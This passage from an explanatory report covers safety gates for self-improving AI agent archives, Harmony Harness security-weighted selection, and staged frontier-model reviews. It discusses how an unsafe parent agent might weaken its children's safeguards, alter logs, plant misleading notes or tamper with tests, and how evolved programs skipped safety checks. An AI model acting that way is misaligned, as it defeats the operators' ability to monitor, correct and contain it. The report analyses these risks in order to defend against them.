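Another part of the study suggests that a strict gate need not prevent useful improvement. Over 288 histories with four kinds of task, it compared full testing from the start with a looser gate that ran only half the tests until generation 4. With full testing, every final program was correct and running costs fell by an average of 43 per cent. With the looser gate, they fell by 61 per cent, but 65 of the final programs were unsafe and only 193 were fully correct. Much of the larger saving therefore came from programs that skipped necessary checks.

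The savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them when each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost under full testing was about 37 per cent below the founder's.

In these tasks, the model could find more efficient programs without passing through unsafe ones, so strict testing did little to limit improvement. The result does not show what would happen if every route to an improvement passed through an unsafe program. The researchers also started from a correct program and had precise rules, which many developers lack. When they tried similar methods on customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, they found no clear evidence that repeated editing made unauthorised actions more common.

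### When the unsafe parent does the editing

The strongest reason to delete an unsafe version is that it may have to run to produce a child. In the DGM, the parent's own harness carries out the next edit. A parent with a harmful tendency could weaken its child's safeguards, alter the logs or plant misleading notes for later versions. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues cannot measure this risk, because a separate model edited their failed programs only as text.

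Shah and Kathrotia warn that systems able to rewrite their own improvement process need strict isolation, and that the programs and logs used for grading should be in storage the agent cannot change. In their general design, a change enters the archive only after it passes validation. Deleting a failed version does not remove the risk entirely, because it has already run during the check. But a version kept as a parent can run many more times, and the sandbox has to contain it every time.

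Unsafe parents also give the gate more chances to miss an unsafe child. Suppose a contained parent has 20 children and 18 inherit its fault. If the gate has a 1 per cent chance of missing each unsafe child, independently of the others, there is about a 17 per cent chance that at least one unsafe child passes. The risk is lower if the children have exactly the fault that the gate caught in the parent, and higher if an edit disguises it.

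An operator can reduce both risks by having a trusted version edit the failed version's code, so the failed version does not run during the edit. This may make the search less effective, since the DGM produced weaker agents when the founding agent wrote every edit. Using a trusted editor only for failed versions should weaken the search less, since versions that passed could still edit themselves. The operator could also keep a failed version's code and logs only as evidence, as the Mendel Gödel Machine does when it shows one agent another's attempts.

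The right policy also depends on the fault. If a version fails to ask for confirmation before deleting files, a sandbox containing only disposable files can contain the damage. If it tampers with its tests or tries to reach the internet, it threatens the containment that makes keeping it reasonable. Such a version should not run as a parent, even if its descendants might score well.

### Security as a second objective

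A safety gate only passes or fails a version, so exceeding the minimum gives that version no advantage in the search. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a goal alongside performance. Its agents write code, which counts as functional if it passes its tests and secure if it withstands known attacks. This tests the code's security, not the agent's own conduct, but the same method could apply to conduct.

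The system keeps a fixed number of harnesses, each the best found so far for a particular balance between the two goals. For each balance, it prefers the harness $H$ with the lowest value of

$$g(H)=\max_j\,\lambda_j\,\lvert z_j^*-f_j(H)\rvert$$

where $f_j(H)$ is the harness's score on goal $j$, $z_j^*$ is the best score on that goal so far, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of the goal. The formula looks only at the goal with the largest weighted shortfall.

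Suppose the best scores so far are 90 for functionality and 95 for security. One harness scores 90 and 60, and another scores 74 on both. A simple average ranks the first higher, by 75 to 74. This method instead compares each harness's largest weighted shortfall from the best scores, so high functionality can't make up for poor security. With weights of 0.5 each, the largest shortfall is 17.5 for the first harness and 10.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

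Yu and colleagues compared several rules on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark for writing secure code in real projects. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Rule for accepting a new harness | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Minimum level of security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted average | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
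| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Requiring a minimum security level raised security by only 3.3 points, the equivalent of one task. Yu and colleagues explain that such a rule rejects every harness below the threshold but does not distinguish between those above it, so security stops improving once it is acceptable.

These tasks guided the search, and the gains shrank on unfamiliar ones. Harmony Harness improved security by 36.6 points on the original tasks and 20.0 points on tasks of a different kind. A version of the DGM that combined both goals into one score gained 20.0 points on the original tasks and none on the others.

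A second objective does not replace a gate. The system may keep an insecure harness because it scores best when functionality is given more weight. To choose a harness for use, the system rates each one by the lower of its two scores and picks the highest, but even that score may be too low. An operator could use a second objective to choose parents and a fixed threshold to decide which harnesses may be used.

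### Reviews between stages

Developers of large models already apply different safety requirements at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, use by the company's staff, and external release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models stay in sandboxes. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

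A model that is not ready for staff to use can therefore stay in research, much as a failed version can stay in an archive without being approved for use. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's process covers whole models, while an archive may hold hundreds of slightly different harnesses, too many to review each one fully.

A review before release would also come too late for a parent that is dangerous in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses a similar concern about training by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This resembles a check on parent eligibility, since further training builds on the existing model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a complete and evidence-based argument about the risks, but OpenAI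 describes that standard as a goal it is still working towards.
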